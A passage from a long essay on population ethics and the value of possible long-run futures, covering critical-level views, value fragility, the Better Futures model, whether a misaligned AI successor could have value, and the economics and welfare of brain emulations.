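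A theory that gives up completeness can still rank some gambles. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, study a framework that allows incomparability but keeps the independence axiom. In this framework, one prospect is better than another if its expected value is higher on every scale in a set. They show that the framework, together with some basic axioms and a principle connecting the good of society to the prospects of individuals, leads to theories with a critical level or a critical range.

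Incomparability is also different from uncertainty. Someone might believe that there is one correct critical level and think it equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. On average, ems at 5 then contribute nothing and ems at 6 contribute a trillion, so this person can rank every future by its expected value. Someone who thinks the futures are incomparable believes there is no single correct level to be uncertain about, so averaging across the range would produce a precise ranking that is inconsistent with their view.

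### Whether human survival is good in expectation

A long debate on the Effective Altruism Forum has combined these moral questions with forecasts about what the future will contain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that a future with humanity is better than one without it, on average over the ways it might go. They mostly assume the total view. They also think nearly all the value at stake lies in futures where humans or their successors, including digital ones, settle space, because those futures would contain by far the most minds.

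They first imagine today's world spread across other planets, with its humans, farmed animals and wild animals. Their model gives a positive result if it weights each creature by its number of neurons, but a negative one if it uses the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight.

Their main argument is that future agents are unlikely to want exactly what we would most deplore. Those agents might share the values we would hold after careful reflection, or they might care about things we consider neutral. Even an AI system that cared only about making paperclips would have no particular aversion to flourishing lives. So people in the future will probably put far more effort into creating happiness for its own sake than misery for its own sake.

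Brauner and Grosse-Holz worry less about deliberate harm than about side effects, such as the suffering of digital minds that others use as tools. Factory farming, for example, came from a taste for meat rather than a wish to hurt animals. They still expect the value in good futures to exceed the disvalue in bad ones. They judge that settling space has positive expected value on most views that give weight to welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority. They think its expected value is negative only if preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness.

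One might favour survival because our descendants could decide later, and more wisely, whether to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this option is worth little, because only fairly decent agents would refrain for moral reasons. They illustrate the point with invented values for four equally likely cases.

| | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering matters much more | −100 | −10, or 0 if they hold back |
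| Happiness and suffering both matter | −5 | 100 |

The option to hold back raises the average from −3.75 to −1.25, but it leaves the −100 unchanged because indifferent agents would go ahead anyway. In a separate model, where the future's value had a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option was worth only 0.07.

They also point out that the universe may not stay empty after us, because another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, aliens might settle our part of space, or a misaligned AI might kill us and then spread. Our considered values probably have more in common with those of our own descendants than with those of any of these replacements. The possibility of replacement matters most to pessimists. Suppose you score a future in which humans settle space at −10, one in which something else does at −20, and empty space at 0. If human extinction carries a 30 per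 cent chance of the second future and otherwise leaves space empty, its expected score is −6, which is better than survival. At a 60 per cent chance, its expected score is −12, which is worse.

This argument changes how likely human extinction is to produce an empty future, not how good an empty future would be. It also depends on who counts as a replacement, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz are inconsistent about this. They define settlement by humans and their successors to include a future in which humanity loses control to an AI that then colonises space, but they later treat misaligned AI as one of the alternatives to such settlement.

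In *A longtermist critique of "The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive"*, Anthony DiGiovanni objects to the 2018 article's symmetric weighing of happiness and suffering because it leads to the very repugnant conclusion. He also finds it plausible that no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering. If so, a future in which most people thrive could still be worse than an empty one, because even a small share of an astronomical population could be a vast number of miserable lives.

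DiGiovanni doubts that wiser descendants would fix this, because any civilisation that survives and spreads will probably be biased towards thinking that existence is good. He also gives pessimists a way to test the argument about replacements. If replacements would do *x* times as much harm as we would, and would appear with probability *p* after our extinction, survival is the lesser evil only if *x* is greater than 1/*p*. With a one-in-ten chance of replacements, they would have to be more than ten times as harmful as us. He thinks the evidence for this is weak, partly because replacements might arrive millions of years later and so reach less of the universe. He still does not favour making extinction more likely, arguing that trying to do so would damage cooperation with people who have other values and could bring about other catastrophes.

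The view that nothing can compensate for intense suffering has the same drawback as lexical priority for human survival, since the slightest added chance of one em's agony would outweigh any number of wonderful lives. One can reject that view without weighing happiness and suffering equally, and intermediate weightings can still give the future negative value. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, argues that uncertainty between the total view and asymmetric views makes it hard to value even a single future whose contents we know. The high stakes that the total view assigns to a large population don't make it decisive, since asymmetric views can assign equally high stakes in the opposite direction.

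A person can also be pessimistic while weighing happiness and suffering equally. Jacy Reese Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, takes the total view and counts a unit of disvalue as much as a unit of value, but he doubts that events will turn out well. He lists humanity's progress against violence and disease, and the benefits that selfish agents get from cooperating, as reasons for optimism. Against these he lists our treatment of animals and of other humans, the use of suffering as a threat, and the likelihood that many future minds will be small, strange and unable to protect their own interests.

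Anthis gave each argument a score and combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent and weakly positive 30 per cent, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how often different methods of adding up subjective scores, his own or other people's, gave each result, not how likely the future is to be bad. He warns readers not to take such estimates too seriously. He concludes that the expected value of human expansion is not highly positive, and that improving the quality of the future should come before increasing its population. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, warns that an effort to secure a long and happy future may lengthen it without making it happy.

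## The view that only a narrow range of futures has most of the value

On this view, the best feasible futures are so good, and so hard to reach by accident, that nearly all others score close to extinction. Human persistence would score near zero even if everyone were happy. So would an unplanned em economy, whose course depends on wages and competition because nobody is trying to make the future as good as it could be. Pessimists such as Anthis also give the future a low score, but they do so because they expect it to contain too much suffering, which this view does not require.

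### Fragile values

In *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human morals in detail, along with the standards we use to revise them. He imagines minds that control everything within their reach and have all but one of our values.

- A mind that never gets bored finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time.
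- A mind that wants pleasant feelings, but doesn't care whether they match reality, feels that it has made a discovery or found true love when it has done neither.
- A mind that places no value on experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

The third case is the machine economy run by minds without experience, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such minds are possible. He thinks several values, but not all, are important enough that losing any one of them would be this bad. He expects a good future to be full of beings whose lives we couldn't understand, but he doubts that such a future would come about by itself. Evolution happened to give humans a taste for novelty for its own sake, and he thinks most other possible minds would explore only as much as was useful, then repeat the best option they had found.

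Yudkowsky admits that the full defence of his claim takes up about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts. His cases are also extreme, since each mind completely lacks a value and alone controls the whole future. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. They may not do so under mild optimisation. For example, two neighbours who disagree about whether knowledge matters for its own sake can still send their children to the same school.

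An em would pass Yudkowsky's test because it has all the values of the person it was copied from, but an em economy might fail it. In Hanson's scenario, employers copy the minds and make the tweaks that raise output. If boredom makes workers less productive, ems who rarely get bored will multiply, and competition could produce a dull future even though no em wanted one.

### Value as a product of factors

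Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion without supposing that a single mind takes control. They start from a future they call common-sense utopia, which many people would be delighted with. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

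This world could still have serious flaws that its inhabitants wouldn't notice. If only conscious experience matters, their lives of striving and friendship may waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. But a society that chose bliss would be making a mistake if knowledge and friendship matter too. People might also ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, or fill the world with nearly identical lives when diversity matters. People have often missed serious flaws in their own societies. Most people since the invention of farming have lived with some combination of slavery, cruel punishment and the subjugation of women, and even the victims often didn't see that these practices were wrong.

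Moorhouse and MacAskill treat value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, to show how one flaw can spoil a good future. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six of these factors, the average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02.

In their toy model, each factor is independently and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The average of one factor is 0.5, so the average product of five is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. They call the 99.9th percentile of the distribution of products the best feasible future, but their usual definition is the 99.99th percentile, so the last column below divides each product by the value at that percentile.

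| Future, with five factors | Product | Score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.05 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 1 |

A future that beats three-quarters of the alternatives scores only 0.05. About one in 160 is mostly great, with a score above 0.5.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The mean product is 0.25 with two factors and 0.001 with ten, and the argument does not determine how many factors there are. If we averaged the five factors instead of multiplying them, more than half of all futures would be mostly great. The results also assume that the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to get one question right may well get the others right. If all five factors always took the same value, about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great.

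The case for multiplying the factors rests partly on an analogy with individual lives. Someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money but severe depression may have a life much closer to the typical one than to the best. That is plausible, but few people would say that such a life has lost 97 per cent of its value. If no factor could fall below 0.5, the mean product of five factors would be 0.24. The model illustrates fragility well, but a separate argument is needed to show that any factor can fall close to zero.

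### Views that are linear in resources

Scale is the most obvious factor that could confine most of the value to a narrow range of futures. On a linear view, a civilisation that uses twice the resources equally well has a future twice as valuable. The total view is roughly linear at large scales. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies we could ever affect at 20 billion, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Those galaxies contain about 10²² stars, so a common-sense utopia around a single star would achieve at most about 10⁻²² of it.

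Human persistence fails for the same reason if humans never leave the solar system. So does the Earth-bound digital future, which is ten thousand times more valuable on the total view. The ratio between the two is unchanged, but the value of both is so close to zero on this view that a tiny chance of a best feasible future would be worth more than either.

An em civilisation might do better if it spread, but on a linear view it would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the value of different uses is probably fat-tailed, so that a few uses are enormously better than the rest. They mention that Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and that Dostoevsky said much the same of the moments of bliss his epilepsy brought. They suspect both men of exaggerating. They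 also cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

The survey is weak evidence, since intensity isn't the same as value and a factor of two isn't very large. But a civilisation able to design minds would have far more options than Russell had. Even someone who gives only a one-in-ten chance that the best use of resources is a million times better than an ordinary good use should expect it to be at least 100,000 times better on average. An em economy wouldn't tend to find that use, because its firms try to maximise output per watt rather than value per watt. If ems filled every galaxy but got a thousandth of the possible value from each, their future would score 0.001.

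Linear views and Yudkowsky's view both count few futures as highly valuable, but the ideal future on either view has almost no value on the other. On linear views, each region contributes separately to the total, so the best future repeats the single most valuable arrangement of matter everywhere. That arrangement might be a whole planet with a long history, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If it is the moment of bliss, the best future closely resembles the one created by the mind without boredom that Yudkowsky describes.

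### Views with an upper limit

On a linear view, a one-in-100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If a near-best future is worth 1, the gamble is worth roughly 10⁻⁵ and the guarantee at most about 10⁻²². Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this looks fanatical. The natural remedy is a bounded view, which limits how good a future can be, but they argue that most bounded views are nearly as hard to satisfy.

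Some views put the limit on the value of the whole universe, which is probably far larger than the part we can observe and may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations. Whatever humanity adds is then a tiny change to the total, and a smooth curve is almost straight over so short a stretch, so in practice these views are linear again. They also make the score of a human utopia depend on whether there are aliens too distant for us ever to meet, which many people will find a good reason to look for a different kind of limit.

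The alternative is to limit the difference that humanity makes. Such a view might total the good and the bad separately, limit each total, and then combine them, or it might subtract the bad from the good and then apply a limit. This choice matters a lot. Let *x* be an amount of good, with one common-sense utopia as the unit, and suppose its value is *x*/(*x* + 1). One utopia is then worth 0.5, and no amount of good is worth more than 1. Suppose also that bad things count against a future as much as equal amounts of good count for it.

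| Future | Good and bad valued separately | Bad subtracted first |
|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia and nothing bad | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10²² star systems, one of them as bad as a utopia is good | 0.5 | Almost 1 |
| 10²² star systems, two of them that bad | 0.33 | Almost 1 |
| A million good galaxies, a million bad ones, and one utopia | Almost 0 | 0.5 |

If we value good and bad separately, a universe of flourishing civilisations with two miserable star systems scores lower than a single utopia. One part in 10²² of the world's wealth, which is about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent. On this view, a mostly great future would have to be almost entirely free of bad things, so an em civilisation with any real amount of misery could not qualify, however well everyone else lived.

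Moorhouse and MacAskill find only one easygoing view, meaning one on which a wide range of futures is mostly great. This view subtracts the bad first. They still think it implausible. In the last row of the table, adding one happy star system to a universe half full of horrors raises its value from 0 to 0.5. They also think there is probably no limit to how bad a future can be, and in that case the view can easily favour extinction. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a future worth −10,000 would outweigh the near-certainty of a future worth 1.

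There is therefore a view that gives human persistence a high score, though it has awkward implications. So does every other view in this debate, and the claim that a one-in-100,000 gamble is better than a guaranteed utopia seems at least as hard to believe as anything in the last column.

### Two opposite errors about digital minds

Even a common-sense utopia requires settling how humans and digital minds will live together, and Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two ways of getting this badly wrong.

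People might give digital minds too few rights. If humans own them like software, the minds may suffer. Even if they don't suffer, their lives may be far worse than they could have been. Switching one off may amount to a death, and this would happen on an enormous scale. Owning a being with moral status might also be wrong in itself, even if the being enjoys its work.

Or people might give digital minds too many rights. Digital minds can multiply much faster than humans, so equal votes would soon give them control of society. With a trillion ems and ten billion humans, humans would have about 1 per cent of the vote. If there is something distinctively important about human values, the result could be the loss of nearly everything worthwhile.

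However, few people should fear both errors equally. People have little reason to mind being outvoted by digital minds if they think those minds matter as much as humans and have values as good as ours. Someone who cares only about human values may not mind much if ems are property. The two errors together show that no policy is safe on every moral view, but the claim that only a narrow range of futures has most of the value has to hold within each view. Society might also avoid the worst of both errors by protecting the welfare of digital minds while limiting how quickly anyone can create new voters.

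### What survival is worth if most futures score low

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses a calculation to show what low scores imply for our priorities. He supposes that we have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and that, if we avoid it, the future will achieve 10 per cent of the value of a best feasible future.

| | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
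| As things stand | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | – |
| Survival becomes certain | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Survival leads to a best feasible future | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 | 0.72 |

If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and would then achieve 10 per cent of the possible value, raising that 10 per cent to 100 would gain 36 times as much expected value as removing the risk to survival. Raising it to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing the risk. The ratio is 361 with a 95 per cent chance of survival and 5 per cent of achievable value, and 9,801 with 99 and 1 per cent.

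The figure of 36 compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. Improving the future by one percentage point is only eight times as valuable as improving the odds of survival by one point. The ratio also depends on the low score for surviving futures, which the argument was meant to support. If those futures achieved half of what was possible, the ratio would fall to 4. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection is that nobody knows how to improve the long-run future reliably. He claims only that the two goals are of roughly similar priority.

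A narrow target isn't necessarily an unlikely one. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, in an essay collected in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. One could defend Hanson's 5 for the em future in the same way, as a bet that whatever civilisation follows the em era will find the target and aim for it.

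### Successors with different values

MacAskill gives roughly zero value to a future in which misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with ours, takes over. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether such a future must have so little value. He called an AI system a good successor if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of building an aligned AI, one that tries to do what people want. If extinction scores 0 and the future under aligned AI scores 1, a good successor scores at least 0.9.

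Christiano separates the question of whether an AI can suffer from the question of whether we should be glad for it to get what it wants. We might owe a conscious AI kindness and still have good reason not to give it the galaxies. People who expect to welcome whatever AI does tend to compare it with our children, but he thinks a comparison with corporations is just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo could spread through space maximising something like profit, and it is far from obvious that this would have any value. He thinks an AI's preferences matter far more for the long-run future than its experiences do.

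The same distinction applies to ems. An em civilisation could fill the universe with things of little value even if every em had a happy life, and ems who had a hard time during a brief early era might later build something wonderful.

Christiano nevertheless thinks that some AI systems with values different from ours would be good successors. His main example, which he admits is impractical, is a civilisation that evolved inside a computer simulation of Earth. Its members would have come from much the same process as we did. He doubts that goodness depends on the fine details of our history, such as whether our planet is 10 per cent larger or smaller than theirs. He also appeals to the golden rule. If such people could either risk extinction or let us inherit their world, we would want them to let us inherit it.

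He then imagines many civilisations doing this for one another. Each would simulate another, check whether its members would show the same generosity to a third, and hand over control only if so. Generous civilisations would in effect swap homes without having to risk extinction.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much a successor has to share with us. Yudkowsky thinks it must inherit a lot of detail from human morals, while Christiano thinks a similar origin may be enough. Ems do well on both tests, at least when they are first copied. Christiano tentatively guessed that unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the expected value lost by failing to align it, though he thought more reflection could move the figure down to zero or above 90 per cent. He still preferred aligned AI, because it would leave people free to decide later what kind of successors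 they wanted.

### Futures worse than extinction

Readers of the *Better Futures* essays objected that the product model leaves out negative futures. The model multiplies factors between 0 and 1, so its result can't be negative, yet a civilisation might spread wild-animal suffering to other planets or create digital minds only to exploit them. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse agreed that such futures are neither negligible nor very unlikely. He said he and MacAskill had set them aside to keep the argument focused on making good futures better.

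That is a fair way to limit an essay, but the model would be hard to repair. If one of the five factors could range from −1 to 1, half of all futures would be worse than extinction and the mean would be exactly 0. If two factors could, a future in which both were negative would have positive value, because the factors are multiplied. A sensible version of the model would therefore have to subtract the suffering of exploited minds rather than multiply by it.

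Negative futures also affect the figure of 36. If surviving futures were worth slightly less than nothing on average, making survival more likely would do harm. In a note in *Better Futures*, MacAskill weights bads such as suffering around four to ten times as heavily as goods such as happiness. Suppose a civilisation devotes 90 per cent of its resources to happiness and the other 10 per cent produces equally intense suffering. At a weight of four, the balance is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. At a weight of ten, it is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the civilisation would be worse than extinction. MacAskill expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of bads, and suspects that pursuing the best futures is generally a higher priority than preventing the worst.

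### Wonderful worlds with scores near zero

Many people will find it absurd to call a world of a hundred billion happy people nearly worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves say it "seems bizarre" to prefer a slim chance of eutopia to a guarantee of something extraordinarily good.

One of their answers is that the scores are relative. Common-sense utopia would be wonderful in absolute terms, and a low score means only that something else would be far better. In his answers on the Forum, Moorhouse acknowledged that scoring a good world as a fraction of a best feasible future can make it sound barren, but he stressed that all its joy and freedom would be real.

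This answers the objection to the word "worthless" but not the objection to the gamble. Someone who can't believe that a one-in-100,000 chance of something better would be better than a guaranteed utopia is rejecting the comparison that defines the score, not confusing relative with absolute value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that our intuitions mislead us. People tend to think one particular thing would make their lives nearly perfect, then find plenty left to want once they have it. We may be making the same mistake about utopia, and might see how much better things could be if we lived there. But people also undervalue good fortune once they get used to it. A citizen of common-sense utopia who longed for something a billion times better might have stopped noticing how good life already was.

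A reader on the Forum suggested that if we will probably miss the best futures anyway, it may be wiser to keep improving the society we have than to aim for a distant ideal. Moorhouse replied that aiming for great futures is a rule of thumb, and that he would be wary of using it to justify desperate gambles. He hoped both approaches would recommend similar steps, such as preventing a small group from seizing power. They could still conflict over ems. A society that wanted steady improvement might settle for a comfortable arrangement between humans and ems, while one that aimed for the best feasible future would have reason to keep that arrangement temporary.

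## Whether digital lives would be good ones

Most of the rankings so far depend on an assumption about what digital lives would be like. Ems might not be conscious, or they might be conscious and have terrible lives. On the total view, these possibilities affect a future's score differently. A smaller chance that ems are conscious reduces the expected value of adding them, which can lower an em future's score towards that of extinction but not below it. Doubts about wellbeing can lower the score further. If conscious ems are equally likely to have lives worth 10 units and lives worth −20, each one is worth −5 on average, and a larger em population makes the future worse.

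### What it would take for an em to feel anything

An em would be conscious if three things were true.

- Experience depends on what the parts of a brain do, not on what they are made of.
- The scan captures all the detail that matters.
- A computer running the emulation really does what the brain does, rather than just describing it.

Functionalism is the view that whether a system is conscious depends on what its parts do. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which 36 per cent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards this view, and no other view had more support.

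Many functionalists rely on the kind of gradual replacement that Peter Gerdes described to Caplan. David Chalmers gave the classic version of the argument in 1996. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, and she still behaves normally. If only neurons could produce experience, hers would have to fade or go out during the process, yet she would still say, and apparently believe, that the sunset looked as red as ever. It is hard to believe that a mind in perfect working order could be so wrong about itself. This is a good reason to favour functionalism, though it isn't proof. People can be badly mistaken about their own experience, as when some who go blind through brain damage insist that they can still see, but their brains are plainly not working properly.

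The argument is also weaker for ems than for the woman. Her chips pass real signals inside her skull, whereas an em on an ordinary computer is a long series of calculations about signals. One specialist who answered Caviola and Saad's survey suspected that experience depends on brain waves. If that means the physical electrical activity, an emulation could calculate the waves perfectly without producing any. Another respondent thought neuromorphic systems, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, were more promising because fewer assumptions have to hold for them to feel anything. Anyone who wanted to upload but worried about this would have good reason to choose neuromorphic hardware.

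An em inherits the organisation of a conscious brain, but a digital mind trained from scratch has to acquire, by design or by luck, the organisation that consciousness requires. A neural network can in principle approximate any computation, including whatever computation underlies experience. But firms train networks to do jobs, and that training may not produce this computation. Some respondents thought that any sufficiently intelligent system would be conscious. Others cited today's AI systems as evidence that a system can be capable without having experiences, but this assumes that today's systems have none.

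The respondents gave a median probability of 88 per cent that some brain simulation could in principle have experiences, and 70 per cent that some machine-learning system could.

### A rich economy with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how an economy could become steadily richer and end up with no one in it to benefit, a result he calls a "Disneyland without children". Suppose the economy starts with conscious ems. An em is a complete human mind, and few jobs need one. An em accountant's fear of spiders and memories of school take up hardware, but her work doesn't require them. A firm could get the same accounts for less by trimming such things away, or by buying standard modules for arithmetic, language and planning. After enough rounds of cost-cutting, the workforce might be a network of specialised modules that don't resemble people or feel anything, even as science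 and industry kept advancing.

In this story, experience disappears without anyone intending it. If only experience matters, the future's score falls to that of extinction without successors, even as every economic statistic improves. A few people would score it higher because they think a system can have interests without feelings. Caviola and Saad asked how likely it was that a computer system with no capacity for experience could still have wellbeing, and the median answer was 10 per cent.

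The story assumes that feeling uses resources and gives no competitive advantage. Hanson doubts this because, as a commenter on Overcoming Bias summarised his view, the parts of our minds that we like are useful features, not accidents that somehow survived competition, so most of them should last in some form. Evolution is also a competitive process, and it produced creatures that feel, but it had to work with living cells and could only modify what it already had. Engineers have other options and may find a way to build capable minds that don't feel, just as aircraft designers found a way to fly without flapping.

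An unfeeling workforce is also not a disaster in itself. Bostrom's economy is worthless because there are no conscious owners left either. In the discussion of *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, an online list of ways to avoid a future of near-subsistence incomes, one participant relays Carl Shulman's suggestion that specialised AI systems, which we would not consider sentient, might do most work more efficiently than anyone else. Conscious beings who owned those systems could all be rich. Caplan is cheerful about ems because he thinks they would feel "no more pain than paper in a paper-shredder", though he expects people to treat them as property.

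### Why copying drives wages down

Suppose the hardware and power for one em cost $100 a year, and an em programmer can earn $1,000. Anyone with the right to copy a good programmer can run another one, pay its costs and keep up to $900. As more copies compete for work, the going rate falls, and copying stops being profitable only when a programmer earns barely more than $100.

Human wages don't usually behave like this, because a new programmer takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and parents don't have children in order to collect their salaries. One person willing to accept less also can't replace all the other workers, whereas a single em programmer can be copied to fill every programming job in the world. An em that holds out for $300 doesn't get copied, and its refusal doesn't raise the going rate.

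Bill Woolsey, an Econlib reader, asked why anyone would want so many ems, since they aren't a by-product of sex. In this example the motive is profit. As long as a copy's work brings in more than its hardware costs, an employer, an investor or the em it was copied from keeps the difference. Enforceable limits on copying would therefore keep wages up. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* suggests that a world government might impose such limits, or that well-defended nations might each limit their own numbers. Hanson replied that such nations might protect their own incomes, but that the worldwide median income could still fall.

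For an em, subsistence means being able to pay the rent on a computer. A poor em lacks time, because although a virtual penthouse may be almost free, an hour spent enjoying it uses as much rented hardware as an hour of work. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* describes how an em with only $10 in savings could retire by slowing itself down a thousandfold. Its hardware would then cost 10 cents a year, which a bond paying 1 per cent would cover, and it would experience one week of retirement roughly every twenty years.

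Employers could also give ems holidays at almost no cost. For example, one em could take every day off while its employer makes a thousand copies of it each morning, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy would remember a life of constant leisure and start the day refreshed, yet only one in 1,001 of the days these ems live would be a day off. Their lives would be very good if a good life is one that its owner looks back on with satisfaction. But if what matters is how each hour feels, the quality of their lives would depend almost entirely on whether they enjoy their work.

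Caplan argued in Bet On It's *Good News About Subsistence* that subsistence needn't be grim. He pointed out that if biological humans multiplied until the average person could afford only two children, anyone willing to have one fewer could still buy plenty of entertainment, art and science. Unfortunately, this doesn't carry over to ems. Parents save a lot of money by forgoing a child, but a copied em pays for its own hardware, so once wages have fallen to the cost of that hardware, an em gains nothing by not making a copy.

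Ems might still enjoy their lives, since employers would copy exceptionally productive people, many of whom love their work. But competition guarantees only that the most common ems will be willing to work, not that they will be happy. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) predicts that most uploads would come to value life "even when life is hard or short", because minds with that attitude would be copied most. An em's wish to go on living would then be weak evidence that its life was good, because its ancestors were selected for having that wish.

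### Better lives or more of them

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong challenged Hanson about this in an online discussion of what Armstrong called "Malthusian copying". The term refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued that population growth tends to cancel out any rise in income. Armstrong objected to a future of copied minds with little individual choice, a great deal of death and possibly a lot of pain.

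Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think the typical animal and the typical human in history had lives not worth living. He argued that if those lives were worth living despite hunger and disease, it would be surprising if ems' lives were not, since ems need not suffer from either. He also thought that deleting copies would not fill the em world with fear, because the terror people feel at death depends heavily on their psychology and how they think about death. He suspected that Armstrong most wanted to stop change, so that people like himself would stay in charge.

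Armstrong said he would rather people in the past had lived better lives than that more people had lived. He denied that he was protecting his own kind. He said he would gladly accept a world without mathematicians, men, academics or white people, and without himself or any copy of him, to avoid the Malthusian future.

Another participant asked Hanson to compare the em future with life now. Hanson didn't think that was a realistic choice, so he compared a future in which ems arrive with one in which they don't. If they arrive, he said, trillions of ems with lives worth living will join the billions of people who would have been alive anyway, and will live about as well as those people. He wrote that this outcome "sounds good to me."

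Hanson mostly compared an em future with one that has no ems, while Armstrong mostly compared it with other ways a future full of change might go, so both can be right. For example, ems could be added in two ways to a population of ten billion humans with lives worth 50 each.

| Future | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 0.5 trillion |
| Humans and a trillion ems at 1 | 1.5 trillion |
| Humans and 100 billion ems at 50 | 5.5 trillion |

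Unrestricted copying is better than having no ems, as Hanson says, and fewer but happier ems are better still, as Armstrong would hope. They would really disagree about value if each of the trillion ems had a life worth 10. That future would total 10.5 trillion, and somebody who cared only about the total would prefer it to the future with 100 billion happier ems. Hanson and Armstrong also disagreed about how much choice anyone has. Hanson thought we might make an em world arrive a bit sooner or more smoothly, but that we can't choose between very different outcomes. Even so, he told Armstrong that a forecast of what happens with little regulation could help people who wanted to regulate.

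Hanson's argument from history depends on most past lives having been worth living, and it is hard to know whether they were. People's reluctance to die doesn't show that they were, because a life can be worth continuing without having been worth starting. One participant in the discussion, a translator in her fifties with a husband and a cat she loved, had no wish to die but couldn't tell whether the good in her life had outweighed the bad. If someone proposed creating another woman to live the same life, she said, she would ask why on earth they wanted to. Hanson's score for the em future depends on trillions of lives being worth starting.

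In a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 18*, part of the online guide to Bostrom's book, Hanson advises people who recoil from the em era to look at it first as its typical residents see it, including what they enjoy and take pride in. This is a good way to understand any unfamiliar society, but a less reliable way to judge one whose members exist because they approve of it, especially if employers can edit minds that don't. Hanson concedes that if people still want to disown such descendants after looking closely, he can't confidently say they are wrong.

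### Whether ems would be slaves

The ems described so far are free but poor workers. In July 2016, Caplan argued on Econlib that most ems would in effect be slaves with little human personality.

1. Most people, and therefore most legal systems, would not regard ems as human.
2. Humans would initially decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and with no moral or legal barriers they would follow their own interests.
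3. Apart from such barriers, the only reason not to treat workers as slaves is that owners don't know how much each worker can do.
4. Copying solves that problem. An owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel and see what they achieved, then demand the same of all the others under threat of horrible pain.
5. Humans would select ems for docility, so the ems would be unlikely to rebel later.

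Caplan explained the claim about ignorance, which is the least obvious, with an owner who threatens to execute every slave who produces less than the 90th percentile. The threat is useless because the owner would have to kill nine in ten. But when every worker is a copy of the same mind, all of them can meet the same demanding quota.

His evidence that people would lack sympathy for ems is thin. In a later post on Econlib, he predicted that we would treat them worse than we treat other mammals, and more like characters in a videogame. He cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's feelings change instantly when they learn that someone is a machine. A reader named Kenny recalled a short story about a man racked with guilt for hurting a robot, and asked whether people would really be so harsh towards machines that could beg for their lives and write to their representatives. Caviola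 and Saad's respondents were somewhere in between, expecting the public to underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or benefit, and to give moderate support to basic protections within a decade but little to full civil rights.

Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias with *The Future of Slavery*, a review of the economics of slavery. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, which owners have combined in four ways.

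| Package | What the owner does |
|---|---|
| Full control | Dictates actions and threatens pain, as on galleys, in mines and in cotton fields |
| Mixed control | Leaves details to the slave, rarely inflicts pain and lets the slave keep some earnings |
| Debt | Collects repayments or a share of income, and lets the person choose a job and a home |
| Ransom | Sells the rights back to the person or their associates |

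Full control of slaves worked best for simple, unpleasant tasks. Owners gave slaves more freedom in complex jobs, where motivation and judgement mattered. Most em jobs would be complex, so Hanson expects full control to be inefficient for nearly all of them, and thinks debt would usually give investors what they wanted.

He also argued that slaves have usually been a minority even where slavery was common, at about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. The figure for the South is wrong. Slaves made up at least 25 per cent of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina (Hansen 2016, *Robin Hanson on Slavery*). Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that his figure was for the whole United States. The state figures show how far slavery could spread where it suited the local work.

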